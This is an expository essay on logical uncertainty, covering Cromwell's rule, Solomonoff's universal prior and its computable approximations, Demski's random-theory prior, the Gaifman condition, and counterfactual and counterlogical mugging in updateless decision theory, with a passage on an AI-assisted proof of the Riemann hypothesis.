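# Logical uncertainty and whether a prior over computations can stay fixed

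## Priors, conditioning and uncertainty about computations

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about facts that proof or computation alone can settle, such as a distant digit of pi or the output of a program whose code is known. Statisticians and philosophers have written about it since at least 1950. More recently, researchers working on the theory of artificial agents have asked how a reasoner with finite computing power should assign probabilities to mathematical claims it has not yet settled.

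An agent that needs time to think changes its probabilities as it computes, even if it observes nothing new. This conflicts with a familiar picture of rational belief, in which an agent starts with a fixed set of probabilities, called its prior, and changes its opinions only in response to evidence. What, if anything, stays fixed in an agent whose probabilities change as it thinks? And could a hypothesis that its designers ruled out at the start gain weight later?

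### Conditioning, and what happens at zero

A prior is the set of probabilities an agent starts from, before it takes any evidence into account. Conditioning is the standard way of taking evidence into account. On learning some evidence E, the agent replaces its probability for a hypothesis H with the probability it already gave to H on the supposition that E is true, written P(H | E). Bayes' theorem gives the value:

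P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Cook (2008), in *Musicians, drunks, and Oliver Cromwell*, compares a musician who claims to be able to identify composers with a drunk who claims to be able to predict coin tosses. Each is right ten times out of ten. This evidence makes both claims more probable, but how probable each becomes depends on its prior. Suppose that someone with real ability is always right and a guesser is right half the time, so that a guesser gets ten in a row with probability 1 in 1,024. A prior of one half for the musician's claim then rises to 1,024/1,025, or about 99.9%, while a prior of one in a million for the drunk's claim rises to only about one in a thousand.

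Now let the prior for the drunk's claim be exactly zero:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × 0 / P(E) = 0

A thousand more correct calls would not change this. The resulting advice is to reserve probabilities of 0 and 1 for statements that are logically false or logically true. The statistician Dennis Lindley called it Cromwell's rule, after a letter in which Oliver Cromwell begged his opponents to consider that they might be mistaken. Statistics How To's *Cromwell's Rule* quotes Lindley's advice to "leave a little probability for the moon being made of green cheese".

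Conditioning can raise a very small prior probability to a high one, but it leaves a prior of zero at zero. In *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence*, the British mathematician I. J. Good (1950) gives an example much like that of the drunk. A man who may have extrasensory perception guesses the results of repeated fifty-fifty spins. Good puts the initial probability that the man has the gift somewhere between 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻³, and supposes that the gift would make each guess right three times in four. Each correct guess then multiplies the odds that he has the gift by 1.5. Even if the initial probability were 10⁻²⁰, 114 correct guesses in a row would make the gift more likely than not.

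Conditioning is undefined when an agent observes something to which it assigned probability zero. If H is the only hypothesis under which E could happen, and H has probability zero, then E also has probability zero, and the formula gives zero divided by zero. A prior that assigns zero to a hypothesis that is not logically impossible is called dogmatic, and much of what follows is about whether an agent can ever recover from such a prior.

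### An unseen coin and an uncomputed digit

Conditioning suits an agent that is waiting for new information. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, distinguishes this situation from another using the example of a computer with an input wire and an output wire. Someone who knows exactly which algorithm the computer runs can still be unsure of the output, either because the input came from a coin toss they didn't see or because they haven't done the calculation themselves. The second kind of uncertainty can arise even when nothing is hidden, for example when the computer is working out whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even or odd.

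Thinking can reveal the digit without any new observation, but it can't reveal how the coin landed. Uncertainty about the digit is therefore logical, while uncertainty about the coin is empirical. Most real problems involve both kinds, since people are usually unsure both of the facts and of what follows from them.

The natural probability to assign to each possible value of an uncomputed digit is one tenth. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, uses the example of the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi, which was far beyond anyone's resources to compute. The digit isn't random, since it has one fixed value, but a person offered a bet on it would still do well to treat all ten values as equally likely. Putting 90% on a nine without a reason would look foolish.

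### Why the axioms leave no room for one tenth

That one tenth violates the laws of probability, although it looks sensible. Garrabrant and colleagues give a short argument for this.

Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If an agent's probabilities respect logical implication, it must give φ a probability of 0 or 1, so it cannot give φ one tenth. Whenever A implies B, B must be at least as probable as A, because B is true in every case in which A is true. Suppose φ is true. "If A then B" fails only when A is true and B is false, so "if 1+1=2 then φ" holds. It is also provable, because computing the digit proves φ. So φ must be at least as probable as 1+1=2, which has probability 1. If φ is false, the same reasoning gives its negation probability 1, so φ has probability 0.

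The result doesn't depend on an implication between two unrelated statements, which a reader may find unsatisfying. Yuan derives it from three conditions on a coherent assignment of probabilities: a trivially true statement gets probability 1; equivalent statements get equal probabilities; and the probability of any statement A is the probability of "A and B" plus the probability of "A and not B". Given the axioms of arithmetic, every provable statement is equivalent to the trivially true one, so every theorem gets probability 1, however long its shortest proof.

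A coherent agent can be unsure only about statements that its axioms leave undecided. By a theorem that Yuan credits to Haim Gaifman, a coherent assignment of probabilities amounts to a probability distribution over the structures that satisfy the axioms, and all of those structures agree on every theorem. An agent that starts from Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers, can therefore be unsure whether Peano arithmetic is consistent, since those axioms cannot prove their own consistency if they are consistent. But it must be certain of every digit of pi, because a proof from the axioms can settle each one.

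Philosophers call an agent of this kind logically omniscient because it already believes every consequence of its beliefs. An agent can achieve this for a single digit of pi with enough computation, but not for mathematics as a whole, because no program can correctly sort all statements into those that follow from the axioms and those that don't. Garriga Alonso (2018), in *Logical Induction*, a talk at Cambridge, explains that probability theory requires assigning 1 or 0 to each such statement, which no computable agent can do in general.

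The usual defence of the axioms is that an agent who violates them will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that is certain to lose money. In a sense, this applies here too. Suppose an agent sells for ten cents a ticket that pays a dollar if the digit is a 7. If the digit is a 7, the agent's ninety-cent loss was mathematically certain from the start, but only a buyer who had already done the arithmetic could know to take the bet. Blaming the agent for this seems harsh, and Yuan calls the requirement much too strong for a reasoner that is not omniscient. A natural fix is to protect the agent only against bettors who can find their bets with a reasonable amount of computing. Garrabrant and colleagues build on this idea with the logical inductor, a sequence of probabilities for sentences that no efficient betting strategy can exploit without limit.

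### From Good to Hacking

None of this was news in 2016. Good had given the problem a page of the 1950 book, under the heading of degrees of belief concerning mathematical theorems. The example there is whether the millionth figure of pi is a 7. Good observes that the probability has to be 1 or 0, that one tenth is nonetheless the natural judgment "at any rate for betting purposes", and that the book's own theory, like most others, forces the reader to reject it. (Computers have long since reached the millionth figure. It is not a 7.)

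Good's remedy was to change one axiom. The original axiom made equivalent propositions equally probable. The replacement makes them equally probable "if you have seen that" they are equivalent. An agent then becomes certain of a theorem only when it has seen the proof. A set of beliefs that leads to a contradiction becomes "now unreasonable", whereas under the old axiom it would have been unreasonable all along. Whether beliefs are reasonable can therefore change over time. An agent can hold reasonable beliefs on Monday and have to revise them after proving something on Tuesday.

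Good also thought this mattered in practice. Applied mathematicians routinely assume that a sequence has nearly reached its limit because its last three terms are close together, and chess players rely on claims they have not checked. Both save time by acting on a probability for a mathematical statement.

The weaker axiom specifies how probabilities must be related once the agent has seen a connection, but not what they should be before then. Garrabrant and colleagues date two later contributions to 1967. They credit the statistician Leonard Savage with the requirement that a reasoner without better information match the rate at which similar claims are true, which gives the probability of one tenth for a digit of pi. They list the philosopher Ian Hacking among those who, much like Good, apply the rule about implications only after somebody has proved the implication. They object that this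 whole approach leaves the hard part undone. Mathematicians often suspect that two statements are connected long before they can prove it, and a theory of logical uncertainty should specify how much weight to give that suspicion.

### The Riemann hypothesis

For decades the standard example of such a suspicion was the Riemann hypothesis. This conjecture, made in 1859, concerns the zeros of a certain function and bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. Garrabrant and colleagues open their paper with it, noting that there is "quite a bit of evidence" for it but no proof. It no longer serves as an open question. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof found with the company's AI model Claude. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) describes the announcement that a proof "had been found and formally verified"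 as a moment of enormous historic significance.

The Riemann hypothesis is a better example of a changing probability now that it has been proved. Most mathematicians already expected it to be true, as Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) notes, so their probability was high but below 1. The proof raised it to 1 without any new observation of the physical world. The hypothesis had always followed from the ordinary axioms of mathematics, and a coherent agent holding those axioms would have given it probability 1 in 1859.

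The day after the announcement provides a smaller and cleaner case. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step of an argument. Before the checks came in, the Oxford mathematician James Maynard put the chance that the proof was correct at 98 to 99%, according to *Century-old maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI, claims Anthropic mathematician* (2026). Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026) reports that on 21 November two independent groups announced that they had confirmed the proof and had "full confidence" in the result. The file was already public when Maynard gave his estimate, and running checkers on it closed the gap of one or two percentage points. This is almost exactly Garrabrant's example of the computer with the known algorithm.

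The groups' statement mattered only as a report of a computation, since anyone with the hardware and time could have run the same checkers and learned the same thing without it. A mathematician who reads the statement does observe something, but for people, computing is never completely separate from observing, because they see even their own pencil marks through their eyes.

### Three things "fixed" can mean

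If a probability can move from 98% to nearly 100% with no new evidence about the world, then "the prior stays fixed" needs a more exact definition. The phrase can mean at least three things, and which of them are true varies across the cases in the following sections.

- **Fixed definition.** The rule that generates the probabilities stays the same. Take the rule "one tenth for each value of the digit until the calculation finishes, then 1 for the value it gives". Nobody ever edits that rule, yet the number it produces for "the digit is a 7" goes from one tenth to 0 or 1.
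- **Fixed numbers.** The probabilities the agent has actually computed stay the same. An agent that wrote down one tenth on Monday and still uses one tenth on Friday, after finishing the calculation, has fixed numbers.
- **Fixed trade-offs.** The agent goes on accepting the same exchanges between possible worlds: how much it would give up if things are one way in order to gain something if they are another way.

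Textbooks seldom distinguish a prior's definition from the probabilities it implies. An omniscient agent doesn't need the distinction, because it knows all those probabilities as soon as it has the definition. Conditioning on evidence gives it new probabilities but leaves the prior unchanged. An agent with a finite computer has the definition and a current estimate of the probabilities it implies, and that estimate can keep changing while the definition stays fixed. Solomonoff's universal prior, the subject of the next section, is the best-known example. Its definition fits on one line, but no computer can finish calculating its probabilities.

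Suppose an agent thinks some digit is equally likely to be even or odd. It should then be willing to lose a dollar if the digit is even in return for gaining more than a dollar if it is odd. Later it computes the digit and finds that it is even. An agent that conditions on this result will no longer give up any money for a gain in the odd case, because it now gives that case no weight. An updateless agent follows the policy its prior rated best, without first conditioning on what it has learned, so it may still accept the original trade-off even though it knows the digit is even.

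An agent's choices depend on probability multiplied by how much the agent cares about the outcome. If it halves its probability for some world and doubles the value it places on everything that happens there, it makes the same choices as before. So even a complete record of its choices may not reveal whether its probabilities changed.

### Whether a zero stays zero

None of the three meanings determines whether a probability of zero stays zero. An agent that conditions may change nearly all its probabilities every day and still keep every zero it began with. A definition can also stay the same while one of its zeros disappears. For example, a crude program could output probability 0 for "this large number has a divisor other than 1 and itself" until its search finds such a divisor, and probability 1 from then on. Conditioning can never raise a probability from 0 to 1.

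That program is a poor reasoner because it is certain of something it hasn't proved. Garrabrant and colleagues extend Cromwell's rule to mathematical statements, so that a reasoner should assign one a probability of 0 or 1 only after it has been proved or disproved. They add a weaker version for reasoners that, unlike a Bayesian, can move away from 0 and 1. Such a reasoner should not get stuck at either value on a statement that nobody has proved or disproved.

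A designer can permanently exclude a hypothesis by giving it a prior probability of zero, provided the agent changes its beliefs only by conditioning. But if zero is just the probability the agent has computed so far, more computation may raise it.

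## Solomonoff's prior run on a finite computer

In 1964 the American researcher Ray Solomonoff described a prior that covers every hypothesis a computer program can express. A hypothesis here is a program that prints a string of bits, and the string encodes everything the agent will observe. A program p that is |p| bits long has weight 2^−|p|, so each extra bit halves the weight. The probability that the agent's observations begin with a string x is the combined weight of all the programs whose output begins with x:

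M(x) = Σ 2^−|p|, summed over every program p whose output begins with x

Solomonoff's prior, also called the universal prior, amounts to writing a program by tossing a coin for each bit and then running it, so any particular three-bit program comes up one time in eight. The programs run on a universal machine, which can simulate any other computer given the right instructions. No program counted in the prior is the beginning of another, so the programs' probabilities add up to at most 1.

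After seeing x, the agent forecasts the next bit a by dividing M(xa) by M(x). This is ordinary conditioning, which removes the programs that printed something other than x and keeps the relative weights of the rest. *Solomonoff-Inspired Hypothesis Ranking with LLMs for Prediction Under Uncertainty* (2025) restates this rule alongside the formula.

The universal prior satisfies Cromwell's rule for every computable sequence, since each has a program and every program has positive weight. A forecaster who uses this prior also learns fast. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) cites a bound on the number of errors. If a forecaster who knew the true process would make E errors, one who used the universal prior would make at most E plus some multiple of the square root of E.

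Solomonoff's prior depends on the choice of machine, which is a weak point. On an ordinary machine, the program for "zeros for ever" is shorter than the program for "ten zeros, then ones", but on a perverse machine it is longer, so the two machines give opposite forecasts after ten zeros in a row. The usual reply, which *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth 2022) sets out in detail, is that each machine can imitate the other with a fixed number of extra bits. The two priors therefore never differ by more than a fixed factor on any string, and with enough data their forecasts almost surely converge.

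### Approaching the prior from below

No computer can calculate these forecasts exactly. If one could, somebody could write a program that calculates the forecast for each bit and prints whichever bit the forecast makes less likely (either one, in a tie). Every printed bit would have a forecast probability of at most one half, so M would give the first t bits a probability of at most 2^−t, which shrinks towards zero as t grows. But this program has some fixed positive weight, and M must give its output at least that much probability, which is a contradiction.

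A computer can still approximate M(x) by running all the programs in parallel, a few steps at a time, and adding 2^−|p| to a running total whenever a program p finishes printing x. The total never goes down, and it approaches M(x) in the limit. But the computer has no general way to tell how far below M(x) the total still is, because a program that has printed nothing for a billion steps may print something on the next one.

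But an agent needs forecasts, and a forecast is a ratio of two such totals. Some programs also stop printing, so M(0) and M(1) add up to less than 1, and the agent has to rescale them. A ratio of two rising numbers can move either way. Leike and Hutter prove that the rescaled and conditional probabilities are only "limit computable". A program can produce an estimate at any moment, and the estimates converge, but nobody can know when they are close. Neth stresses that they need not get closer at every step.

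### Three programs

As a toy example, suppose there are only three programs, with weights 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The first prints 0, the second prints 1 immediately, and the third prints 1 after 1,000 steps.

Before step 1,000, the programs the agent has seen print 0 have total weight 1/4, and those it has seen print 1 have total weight 1/8, so its rescaled probability for 1 is 1/8 divided by 3/8, or 1/3. At step 1,000 a third program, of weight 1/8, prints 1, which raises the probability to 1/2. No program's weight changed, and the agent observed nothing. If a fourth program, also of weight 1/8, prints 0 after a million steps, the probability falls to 2/5.

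| Steps run | Weight found for 0 | Weight found for 1 | Probability of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/3 |
| 1,000 to just under a million | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| A million or more, with the fourth program | 3/8 | 1/4 | 2/5 |

In the terms of the previous section, the numbers change even though the definition is fixed, so the bets the agent will accept change too. At step 999 it would accept 34 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the next bit is 1, and two steps later it would want at least 50 cents.

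If the second program is removed and the first and third remain, the agent finds no weight for 1 until step 1,000, so its computed probability of a 1 is zero until then. If a 1 turned up at step 500, conditioning on it would mean dividing zero by zero. An agent that waited until step 1,000 would find that the probability, by definition, had been 1/3 all along. The computed probability was zero only because the computation was unfinished, since the prior had never ruled out a 1.

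### Deleting a program

A designer may want to exclude a hypothesis, for example because of the argument, discussed later, that beings simulated inside some of the programs could manipulate the universal prior. The obvious method is to find the program that encodes the hypothesis and remove it.

Deleting a program does very little on a universal machine, because any program can be padded with instructions that have no effect, giving endless longer programs that print the same thing. Suppose the designer deletes the third program in the example, which is three bits long, and a five-bit program prints the same 1. The five-bit program is two bits longer, so it has a quarter of the deleted program's weight, or 1/32. Once it has finished running, the probability of 1 is 5/32 divided by 13/32, about 38%. Without the deletion, it would have been 9/32 divided by 17/32, about 53%.

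So the surviving version starts with a quarter of the deleted version's weight. Two observations would make up the difference if the hypothesis made each of them twice as likely as its rivals did. The designer can go on to delete the five-bit version, and could in principle delete every version up to a million bits long, but deleting programs one at a time only makes the hypothesis less probable, never impossible. The remaining versions would still have a tiny positive weight, and conditioning can raise any positive weight.

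### Excluding a behaviour

The designer wants to exclude every program that *behaves* like the third one, whatever its text. No algorithm can identify exactly those programs, because of a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Rice's theorem applies to any property that depends on what programs compute rather than how their code looks, if some programs have the property and others lack it. It shows that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has that property.

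For example, no algorithm can perfectly filter for programs that print a 1 at some point. For any program Q, we can write a new program that runs Q with its output suppressed and prints a 1 if Q finishes. A perfect filter would then reveal whether Q finishes, which Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do for every Q. The third program is a mild case of the same difficulty, since a filter that ran it for 999 steps would have found nothing wrong.

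For some behaviours, the designer can discard programs once they are caught. *Logical Prior Probability* (Demski, 2012) considers programs that print claims such as "bit number 40 is a 1", and one variant in the paper discards a program as soon as it prints two claims that conflict. Any program that ever does this has zero weight by definition. But at any given moment, the agent's computed probabilities still include all such programs that have not yet printed a conflicting claim. This reverses the two-program example, where the computed probability was zero and the defined one was positive. The agent may therefore act for a long time on a hypothesis to which its prior gives zero weight.

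Other behaviours can't be detected by running a program for any finite time. Leike and Hutter study a version of the universal prior that excludes every program that eventually stops producing output, since those programs are the reason the probabilities needed rescaling. But a program that has produced nothing for a long time may still produce more later. They prove that for some universal machines, this simple exclusion leaves a prior that is not even limit computable, meaning that no algorithm can produce a sequence of approximations that converges to it.

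### What a designer can still do, and the price

Rice's theorem forbids only a perfect sorting of *all* programs, so a designer can start with fewer.

The simplest choice is a finite list. Somebody could write a thousand programs, understand each one, and leave out anything objectionable. This gives the objectionable programs probability zero, but it does the same to everything else that isn't on the list. If no listed program matches the world, an agent that conditions on its observations will either come to favor the program that fits least badly or, if the programs make definite predictions, rule out all of them.

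A restricted programming language allows infinitely many hypotheses while keeping their behaviour checkable. For example, an algorithm can tell whether two finite-state machines, which have a fixed amount of memory, always produce the same output. The drawback is less obvious than with a list. If the resulting prior is a computable probability distribution, the contrary sequence from the uncomputability proof actually exists. Neth credits this argument to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who gave it in 1963. For any computable prior, a program can print at each step the bit that the prior doesn't favour. The prior never gives the next bit a probability above one half, however many bits came before, and it gives the whole sequence probability zero.

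Neth's simple example of this is the prior that treats every bit as a fair coin toss. Its contrary sequence, with ties going to 0, is all zeros. Each finite run of zeros has positive probability, so the agent never sees anything it considered impossible and conditioning never breaks down. But even after a million zeros, the agent still gives the next bit a fifty-fifty chance of being 0 or 1. A prior can thus give positive probability to everything an agent could ever observe and still give probability zero to a simple infinite pattern.

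The remaining option is to limit running time. The computer runs each program for a set number of steps and counts what it has printed by then. With a limit below 1,000 steps, the probability of 1 in the three-program example stays at 1/3, so this is one of the few ways to get fixed numbers. But the limit excludes hypotheses for being slow, which has little to do with why the designer objected. The second program prints the same 1 as the third and finishes well within the limit. The limit also excludes programs that the designer has no objection to but that need more time.

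If the agent raises the limit over time, its probabilities can change again, but Putnam's argument still applies. Suppose the limit rises on a set schedule, say by a thousand steps for each new bit. The agent's forecasts then come from a computable rule, so some computable sequence contradicts them. The universal prior gives positive weight to the program for that sequence. But the program has to imitate the agent in order to contradict it, so it always finishes too late for the agent to count it.

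Neth also argues that two computable approximations can assign probability zero to different things, in which case their forecasts are no longer guaranteed to converge. He cites a theorem by Nielsen and Stewart that if one prior allows something the other gives probability zero, the first must assign positive probability to the same evidence driving the two towards *maximal* disagreement. Defenders of the universal prior appeal to convergence when challenged on the choice of machine, and to approximations when challenged on computability. Neth argues that they can't use both replies together, and his argument looks right. A designer's choice of approximation may therefore keep affecting forecasts however much evidence comes in.

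The harm from approximation depends on the agent's environment. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) studies predictors, such as neural networks, that learn to imitate a weighted mixture of hypotheses by training on sequences drawn from it. Averaged over environments according to their prior weight, the extra prediction error stays in proportion to the error of the approximation. In an environment with a small prior weight, this extra error can be much larger. An approximate agent may therefore forecast especially badly if a hypothesis that its designer has pushed down to a very low weight turns out to be true.

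Recent work on embedded agents, which are part of the world they model, has found possibilities that the universal prior excludes unintentionally. The standard model of a universal agent is AIXI, proposed by Marcus Hutter in 2000, which uses the universal prior to plan its actions. AIXI is uncomputable, so a world that contains a second AIXI may match none of the hypotheses the first one considers. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) widens the class of hypotheses beyond those that a computer can approach from below. The wider class includes the other agents, but it takes the prior further from anything a machine could run.

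AIXI also has no hypotheses about its own actions and treats itself as separate from the world. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examines the most direct fix, using a universal prior over actions and observations jointly. Researchers had usually assumed without proof that this would fail, and the paper's results are mixed.

### Random theories in place of random programs

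The same pattern appears when the hypotheses are mathematical theories. Demski builds a theory by endlessly drawing sentences at random, with short sentences more likely, and discarding any that contradict those already kept. A sentence's prior probability is the chance that it is eventually kept. Every provable sentence gets probability 1, because it can't contradict a consistent set of sentences, and every refutable one gets 0.

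No computer can carry this out as described, since no general test can determine whether a set of sentences is consistent. Demski's approximation works in rounds. In round t, the computer draws sentences at random, spends time t after each draw looking for a contradiction, and discards the sentence if it finds one. The round ends when the computer has kept the sentence of interest or its negation. The estimate is the share of rounds that end with the sentence itself. Early rounds accept many contradictory theories, but every contradiction has a finite proof, so later rounds catch more of them and the estimate converges to the prior as defined.

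In the discussion under *Some MIRI Workshop Stuff*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one reader asks how this approach would handle someone who knows the rules of arithmetic but not the last digit of the trillionth prime. The reply is that the search for contradictions doesn't go deep enough to reach that digit, so the probabilities stay spread out while obeying whatever laws the search has found. A search that had ruled out even digits and 5 would leave 1, 3, 7 and 9. The reader also objects that checking a thousand random theories takes more work than proving the sentence outright. That seems a fair complaint about the sampling method, but according to the reply, sampling is only one way to compute the prior.

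Excluding a hypothesis works slightly better here than it does with programs, because a designer can start every random theory with the negation of the unwanted sentence. As long as that negation is consistent, the definition gives zero to the sentence and to everything that implies it. Deleting the sentence instead would be useless, because an equivalent sentence would come up and no algorithm can find all the equivalents. As before, the computed values take time to approach the defined ones, so a sentence that implies the unwanted one only through a very long proof keeps some weight until the search finds that proof.

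Convergence is also a weak guarantee. In *Inductive Coherence*, Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016) point out that an approximation could give a theorem any probability until its proof arrived, then jump to 1, and still converge. They propose a stricter standard, under which the approximation must learn any pattern in what is provable that a fast program can identify. They meet this standard with a variant of Demski's prior that draws random programs and reads their output as lists of sentences.

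Even the finished prior assigns some odd probabilities. Hahn (2013), in *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics*, imagines an agent that learns that exactly 90% of 10¹⁰⁰ otherwise unrelated statements are true. The agent should presumably give each statement a probability of about 0.9, but Demski's process gives about 0.5 to the short ones. It tends to draw those first, and it in effect decides each draw by a fair coin toss until the quota of false statements runs out, after about 2 × 10⁹⁹ draws.

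### Attractive priors that no computer can approach

Demski's prior also has trouble with general laws. For example, its probability for the sentence "this program never prints a 1" does not approach 1 as the program runs for more steps without printing a 1, even though each such step confirms the sentence. "The program eventually prints a 1" is consistent with any finite number of these steps, so the chance that the random drawing selects it never falls below some positive minimum.

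In *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012) look for priors that can learn general laws. They impose the Gaifman condition, which requires the probability that every instance of a law holds to equal the limit, as n grows, of the probability that the first n instances hold. They also want the prior to be non-dogmatic. The strictest version of this requirement, which gives positive probability to every sentence that is true in some structure, conflicts with the Gaifman condition. They therefore adopt a milder version and prove that priors satisfying both conditions exist.

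No computer can approach a prior that satisfies the Gaifman condition. Demski gives a short argument for this in Laurent's mailing-list thread *Unifying Probability and Logic for Learning* (2013). Suppose the prior is conditioned on every true fact about numbers that a single calculation can check. It then gets sentences of the form "there is a number such that..." right, because one example proves them, and sentences of the form "for every number..." right by the Gaifman condition. The same argument then applies to sentences one level more complicated, with these sentences in place of the checked facts, and so on up. The prior ends up right about all of arithmetic, which no program can converge to.

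Hutter replied in the thread that the prior was meant as a gold standard for induction, like Solomonoff's, and not as a model of uncertainty about unprovable truths. He conceded that it is much less computable than Solomonoff's, but held that any usable approximation would have to satisfy the Gaifman condition, at least for hypotheses of practical interest. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues disagree in *Logical Induction*, where they list computable approximation as the first requirement.

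Will Sawin and Demski showed at a workshop in July 2013 that there is also a problem with a weaker requirement, under which the prior need only become certain of the true "never" sentences, the simplest kind of general law. *New report* (2014), in which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced their paper, states that a prior that converges on believing all these sentences, and meets some plausible conditions of coherence, must give arbitrarily low probabilities to some short true sentences one level up. "This program prints infinitely many 1s" is a sentence of that higher level.

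Suppose a coherent prior gives probability 1 to every true sentence saying that a program never does something, and a computer can produce estimates that converge to the prior's probabilities. Then for some program that prints infinitely many 1s, the prior gives that fact a probability below 1%. To see why, suppose instead that the prior gave at least 1% in every such case. If a program prints only finitely many 1s, then after some step it never prints another. The prior gives that probability 1, so it gives "the program prints infinitely many 1s" probability 0. A computer could therefore tell the two kinds of program apart by whether its estimates settle near 0 or above 0.5%. But no procedure can do this for every program, even one that may revise each answer any finite number of times. The same argument works for any other positive threshold.

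In the even stronger version quoted in the LessWrong discussion, the prior gives some of these true sentences a probability of exactly zero. This happens even though the designer meant to exclude nothing and asked only that the prior learn the simplest general laws. More computation won't remove the zero, because the estimates converge to it. Demski's 2012 prior avoids this by always reserving some probability for a counterexample to any law it cannot prove.

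## A bet on a digit of pi that the agent later computes

An agent's choices can change as it computes, because its probabilities change. Usually its earlier self would welcome this, since the later self knows more. But in some bets the earlier self would pay to stop the later self from using what it has computed. The best-known example began as a puzzle about a coin.

### Paying after the coin has landed

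Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) describes a predictor called Omega, which is always honest and can work out what anyone would do in any situation. Omega tosses a fair coin. On tails it asks the agent for $100. On heads it gives the agent $10,000, but only if it has worked out that the agent would have paid on tails. After the toss, Omega explains these rules to the agent and says that the coin came up tails.

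Before the toss, a plan to pay is worth

½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950

and a plan to refuse is worth nothing. Once the agent knows that the coin landed tails, paying just costs it $100.

Nesov closes off the easy ways out. The agent first hears of the game after the coin has landed, so it can't have bound itself beforehand, for example by signing a contract to forfeit $1,000 if it refuses. It will never meet Omega again, so it isn't buying a reputation. The coin is even deterministic, so there is no parallel world worth mentioning in which it landed heads and a luckier copy of the agent collected the money. (The case is a little older than its name. A comment under the post notes that the philosopher Kenny Easwaran reported a version by Joshua Von Korff in 2007.)

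An agent that follows either of the two most common theories of rational choice refuses to pay. Causal decision theory ranks acts by their effects, and evidential decision theory ranks them by how good it would be to learn that one had done them. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* points out, however, that the same agent would see the value of agreeing to pay if somebody asked it before the toss. This makes both theories dynamically inconsistent, meaning that the agent's later choices go against the plan it would have made earlier.

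### Choosing a policy

Five months after Nesov's post, Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) described an agent that does pay. According to *Timeline of decision theory*, the post sets out the first version of updateless decision theory but doesn't yet use that name.

Wei Dai's agent treats itself as a program that takes everything it has seen as input and returns an action, and treats the world as a larger program that runs the agent's program, possibly in several places. To choose an action, the agent considers how the larger program would turn out if its own program returned each possible action on that input. In counterfactual mugging, the agent's response to "the coin landed tails, please pay" determines both whether it hands over the money if the coin lands tails and what Omega predicts if the coin lands heads.

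Suppose the agent starts with $100. If its program pays, it ends up with nothing on tails and $10,100 on heads, an average of $5,050. If its program refuses, it keeps $100 either way. The difference is $4,950, as before. The agent does this calculation even after seeing tails, and it never sets the probability of heads to zero.

An updateless agent still responds to evidence. Wei Dai's example is an urn with five red balls and five white ones. The agent must state a probability of red before each draw, and it scores higher the more probability it gave to the colour that comes up. The policy with the best average score is to state the fraction of the remaining balls that are red. An agent following it says 1/2 at first and 4/9 after drawing one red ball, just as an agent that conditions on the draws would. The two kinds of agent act differently only when an action in one possible world affects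 what happens in another.

An updateless agent depends heavily on its prior. Commenters under Nesov's post imagine a second predictor that gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. Let p be the prior probability of meeting this second predictor instead of Omega. A policy of paying Omega is worth $4,950 × (1 − p) and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000 × p, so paying is better only if p is below about 33%. An agent that conditions on what it observes can ignore the second predictor once it meets Omega, but an updateless agent with a p of 40% still refuses to pay, however sure it is that it has met Omega.

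Wei Dai's proposal also had a gap, because to predict how the world program would turn out, the agent has to reason about computations it can't finish. The post assumes a "mathematical intuition" subroutine that supplies the probabilities and calls logical uncertainty an open problem.

### A digit of pi in place of the coin

In counterlogical mugging, the outcome depends on a digit of pi. If the digit is even, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it is odd, Omega gives the agent $10,000, provided the agent would have paid had the digit been even. Vladimir Slepnev's *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) discusses a version in which the agent has to settle how it will decide before it has the resources to compute the digit, but will have plenty by the time Omega asks.

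That timing separates computing from observing. In Nesov's story the agent learns the result by observation, when Omega reports it. Here the agent knows the rules and the algorithm for pi from the beginning and only has to run the algorithm.

Let p be the agent's current probability that the digit is odd, which is the favourable case. The policy of paying if asked is worth

10,000 × p − 100 × (1 − p) = 10,100 × p − 100

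dollars. This is positive only if p is greater than 100/10,100, or 1/101, which is just under 1%.

Suppose the agent reconsiders its policy as the calculation goes on, each time using its latest probability:

| State of the calculation | Probability of odd | Value of a policy of paying |
|---|---|---|
| Not started | 50% | +$4,950 |
| Result is even, with a 2% chance of a mistake | 2% | +$102 |
| Result checked, with a 0.1% chance of a mistake | 0.1% | −$89.90 |
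| Even for certain | 0 | −$100 |

The agent pays in the second row but refuses in the third. It has seen nothing new and Omega's offer is the same, so the extra checking alone reversed its choice.

An agent that reasons this way will refuse whenever Omega asks, because by then it has computed the digit. Omega can foresee the refusal, so the agent gets nothing even if the digit is odd. An agent that always pays when asked loses $100 if the digit is even and gains $10,000 if it is odd.

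Omega's task is harder here than it was with the coin. After heads, Omega can run the agent on the input "tails" and see what it does. If the digit is odd, Omega has to determine what the agent would have done if it had computed the digit and found it to be even. A commenter under Slepnev's post objects that this question has no answer, because an agent that computes an odd digit correctly finds that it is odd. The commenter concedes that Omega could lie to the agent about the digit, provided the agent doesn't check.

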